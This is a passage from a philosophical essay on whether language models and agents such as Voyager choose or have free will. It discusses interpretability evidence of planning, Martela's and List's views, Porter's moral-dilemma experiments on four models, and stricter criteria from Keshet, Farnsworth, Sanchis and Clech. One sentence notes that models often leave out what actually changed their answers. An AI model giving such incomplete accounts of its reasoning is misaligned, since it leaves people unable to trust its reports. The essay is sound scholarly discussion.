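*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an experiment that is closer to McCarthy's idea about frogs. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the model represented possible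 endings in advance, and these representations affected the words that came before them. This is good evidence of planning, but it doesn't show that the model compared two finished lines and preferred one, because the researchers altered the options themselves and not any estimate of how well each would turn out.

Agents built around language models do more of their planning where we can observe it. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes how systems such as Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, divide a goal into subtasks, carry them out, evaluate their own performance and revise their plans. An agent might write down three plans with the expected result of each, then call the model again to pick one. If changing an expected result changes the pick, the whole system meets McCarthy's criterion, whatever happens inside the model. Without that test, we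 can't tell whether the written comparison affects the pick or is like the sentences in the tic-tac-toe table, especially since models often leave out what changed their answers.

### Martela's two agents

In 2025 the philosopher Frank Martela argued that some agents built on language models already have free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he applied ideas from Dennett and List to Voyager and to Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela thinks we have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them. The Debrief's *Does ‘Minecraft’ Have Free Will?* quotes him calling this the "best (and only viable)" way to explain their behaviour.

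The drone Spitenik adds little to the argument because there is no observed behaviour to explain. Voyager is a better example. If it gathers wood and then makes a pickaxe, "it wanted a pickaxe and needed wood first" is a much more useful explanation than a list of the numbers inside its language model. But an engineer could also explain much of its behaviour by describing the loop that proposes a task, attempts it and checks the result. That explanation still refers to goals, so it supports Martela's conclusion more than it undermines it, though it suggests that "only viable" is too strong.

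List is more cautious than Martela about current systems, and says he aims to provide a framework rather than a verdict. He also objects to Martela's distinction between "functional" and "physical" free will because it makes the functional kind sound inferior. List holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind for the functional kind to be inferior to.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List confuses functional autonomy with the kind of free will that makes an agent responsible. It warns that developers could escape blame by pointing to the agency of their systems. It holds that robust free will requires the ability to revise one's ultimate ends in light of what one values, and that this ability presupposes consciousness. List can partly answer this, since he already says, as does Martela,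 that free will is not enough for moral responsibility. The worry about developers is still reasonable, because a company's lawyers may not distinguish free will from moral responsibility.

### Asking models about their choices

*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) looked for compatibilist free will in four language models, now old, by giving them a moral dilemma. Porter reports setting their temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero so that the same prompt would always produce the same answer.

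In the dilemma, a self-driving car must either hit two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. Each model rated both outcomes on a scale from −100 to 100 and then chose. All four sacrificed the passenger. Porter then told each model that the passenger was its mother, and all four chose to hit the pedestrians. Next, Porter increased the number of pedestrians until the model sacrificed its mother, and repeated this with the model's friends watching and pleading with it.

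| Model | Pedestrians needed | Pedestrians needed with friends pleading |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20 | 500 |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 |

Finally, Porter asked the models to review their decisions. All four found inconsistencies, three disagreed with some of their earlier decisions, and two proposed changes to how they would decide. Porter concludes that the models deliberated rationally, responded to reasons and experienced cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their values.

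The models' choices depended on the facts they were given, which is modest evidence that they respond to reasons. In 15 of the 16 decisions in Porter's results, the model also chose the outcome it had rated higher, and in the other the ratings were tied. But a model could produce ratings to match a choice it had already made. Some ratings were also outside the scale, such as o1-preview's −175. A better test would be to change a rating in the transcript and see whether the choice changed with it.

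The evidence for dissonance is weaker still. Porter asked the models to reflect on any dissonance they had experienced, so it isn't surprising that they described some, although they were free to stand by their decisions. They were also describing their feelings about a mother they don't have, and a model can write what a troubled son would say without being troubled itself.

### Stricter criteria

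Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models choose at all. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next word piece, and a sampling procedure picks one. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, but Keshet points out that this randomness doesn't make the model the author of any of them. Models that reason at length before answering may generate several solutions and keep the most common one. Keshet considers this statistical selection too, because the model doesn't recognise the alternatives as competing reasons or commit to one of them. In one conversation it may argue that people ought to keep their promises, and in the next it may justify breaking them, without treating either view as binding.

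Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, but this doesn't show that models can't choose. A model with its temperature set to zero does no random sampling and may still compare options. Keshet also says that models learn only to predict human text, with no sampling during training. That is true of the first stage, but developers then use reinforcement learning on answers the models have sampled. The claim that a process made of word predictions can't involve recognising reasons needs more support. List would reply that nerve cells don't recognise reasons either, although the people made of them do. Keshet's strongest point is about commitment, which researchers could test by checking whether an agent keeps to its decisions across conversations and acknowledges when it hasn't.

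Farnsworth (2017), in *Can A Robot Have Free Will?*, accepts something like McCarthy's criterion but adds to it. The agent must use an internal model of itself to calculate what would follow from its possible responses, and it must evaluate them by a goal it generated itself. It must also have a real chance of enacting more than one option. Above all, it must be a "Kantian whole", which *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* defines as something whose parts exist for and by means of the whole. A heart, for example, keeps a body alive and exists only because the body does. Present-day robots do not meet this condition because their parts come from factories.

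Checking and correcting its own plans doesn't make an agent a Kantian whole, which is a system that produces itself. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) complain in *Genealogies of organizational closure* that people often confuse this kind of self-production with feedback loops and recursive algorithms.

Farnsworth and McCarthy reach nearly opposite verdicts. McCarthy ascribes free will to chess programs and doubts that frogs have it, while Farnsworth denies that robots have it and thinks quite simple organisms may have it if they can learn. Farnsworth's requirement that an agent be a Kantian whole explains why an organism's goals are its own, but it is less clear why choosing should depend on it. If a surgeon replaced more and more of a woman's organs with manufactured ones, she would become less of a Kantian whole, but we wouldn't think she was losing the ability to choose her lunch.

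*A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) requires unpredictability for free will. On this model, an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another at random. In one example, an agent has to travel somewhere less than ten kilometres away. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is good. On a sunny day it decides to walk, but then something it may not fully understand, such as a change of mood, causes it to pick at random among driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is.

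Sanchis argues that without the random stage, the agent would be no different from a program for booking flights. But the random stage does not seem to make the agent freer. If the cabinet robot decided to ask the nurse and then picked an action at random, it might guess a code, and we would call that a fault. List observes that his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they know his preferences, and that he still chooses it. A choice may be predictable simply because the agent has good reasons for it.

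*Artificial Intelligence and Agency* instead proposes judging a system by what it does when its reasons are evenly balanced. It adopts the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that an agent in this position can break the tie by willing something to be a reason. It argues that machines use logic, mathematics, randomness or an arbitrary rule instead. McCarthy's greedy John uses an arbitrary rule, since he takes whichever action is listed second. But it isn't obvious how an observer could tell whether a person had willed a reason or just picked, so the test may be no easier for people to pass.

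Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, sets a condition that no deterministic machine can meet. Substantive agency, as Clech defines it, requires that several continuations be possible, that earlier conditions not fix which one happens, and that the act itself first single one out. The choice must also come from the agent. If the past and the laws already settle that the robot will ask the nurse, its act merely passes on a selection that was already made. Making the selection hard to compute doesn't change this, because the past and the laws still settle it. A coin toss doesn't meet the condition either, because the result would come from the coin rather than the agent.

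Clech even excludes some undetermined choices. If a forecasting module connected to the robot contained exact knowledge of what the robot would do, the act would no longer be the first thing to single out that option, even if the module had no influence on the act. This seems too strict, because a correct forecast needn't reduce the agent's control.

Clech doesn't dispute that List's notion is useful, and accepts that a determined agent which responds to reasons can be appropriately praised and blamed. Clech and List disagree about whether that is enough for free will, and examining the machine won't resolve their disagreement. A hospital that adopted Clech's definition wouldn't need our procedure, because once it knew that the robot was deterministic, nothing else it found inside could change the verdict.
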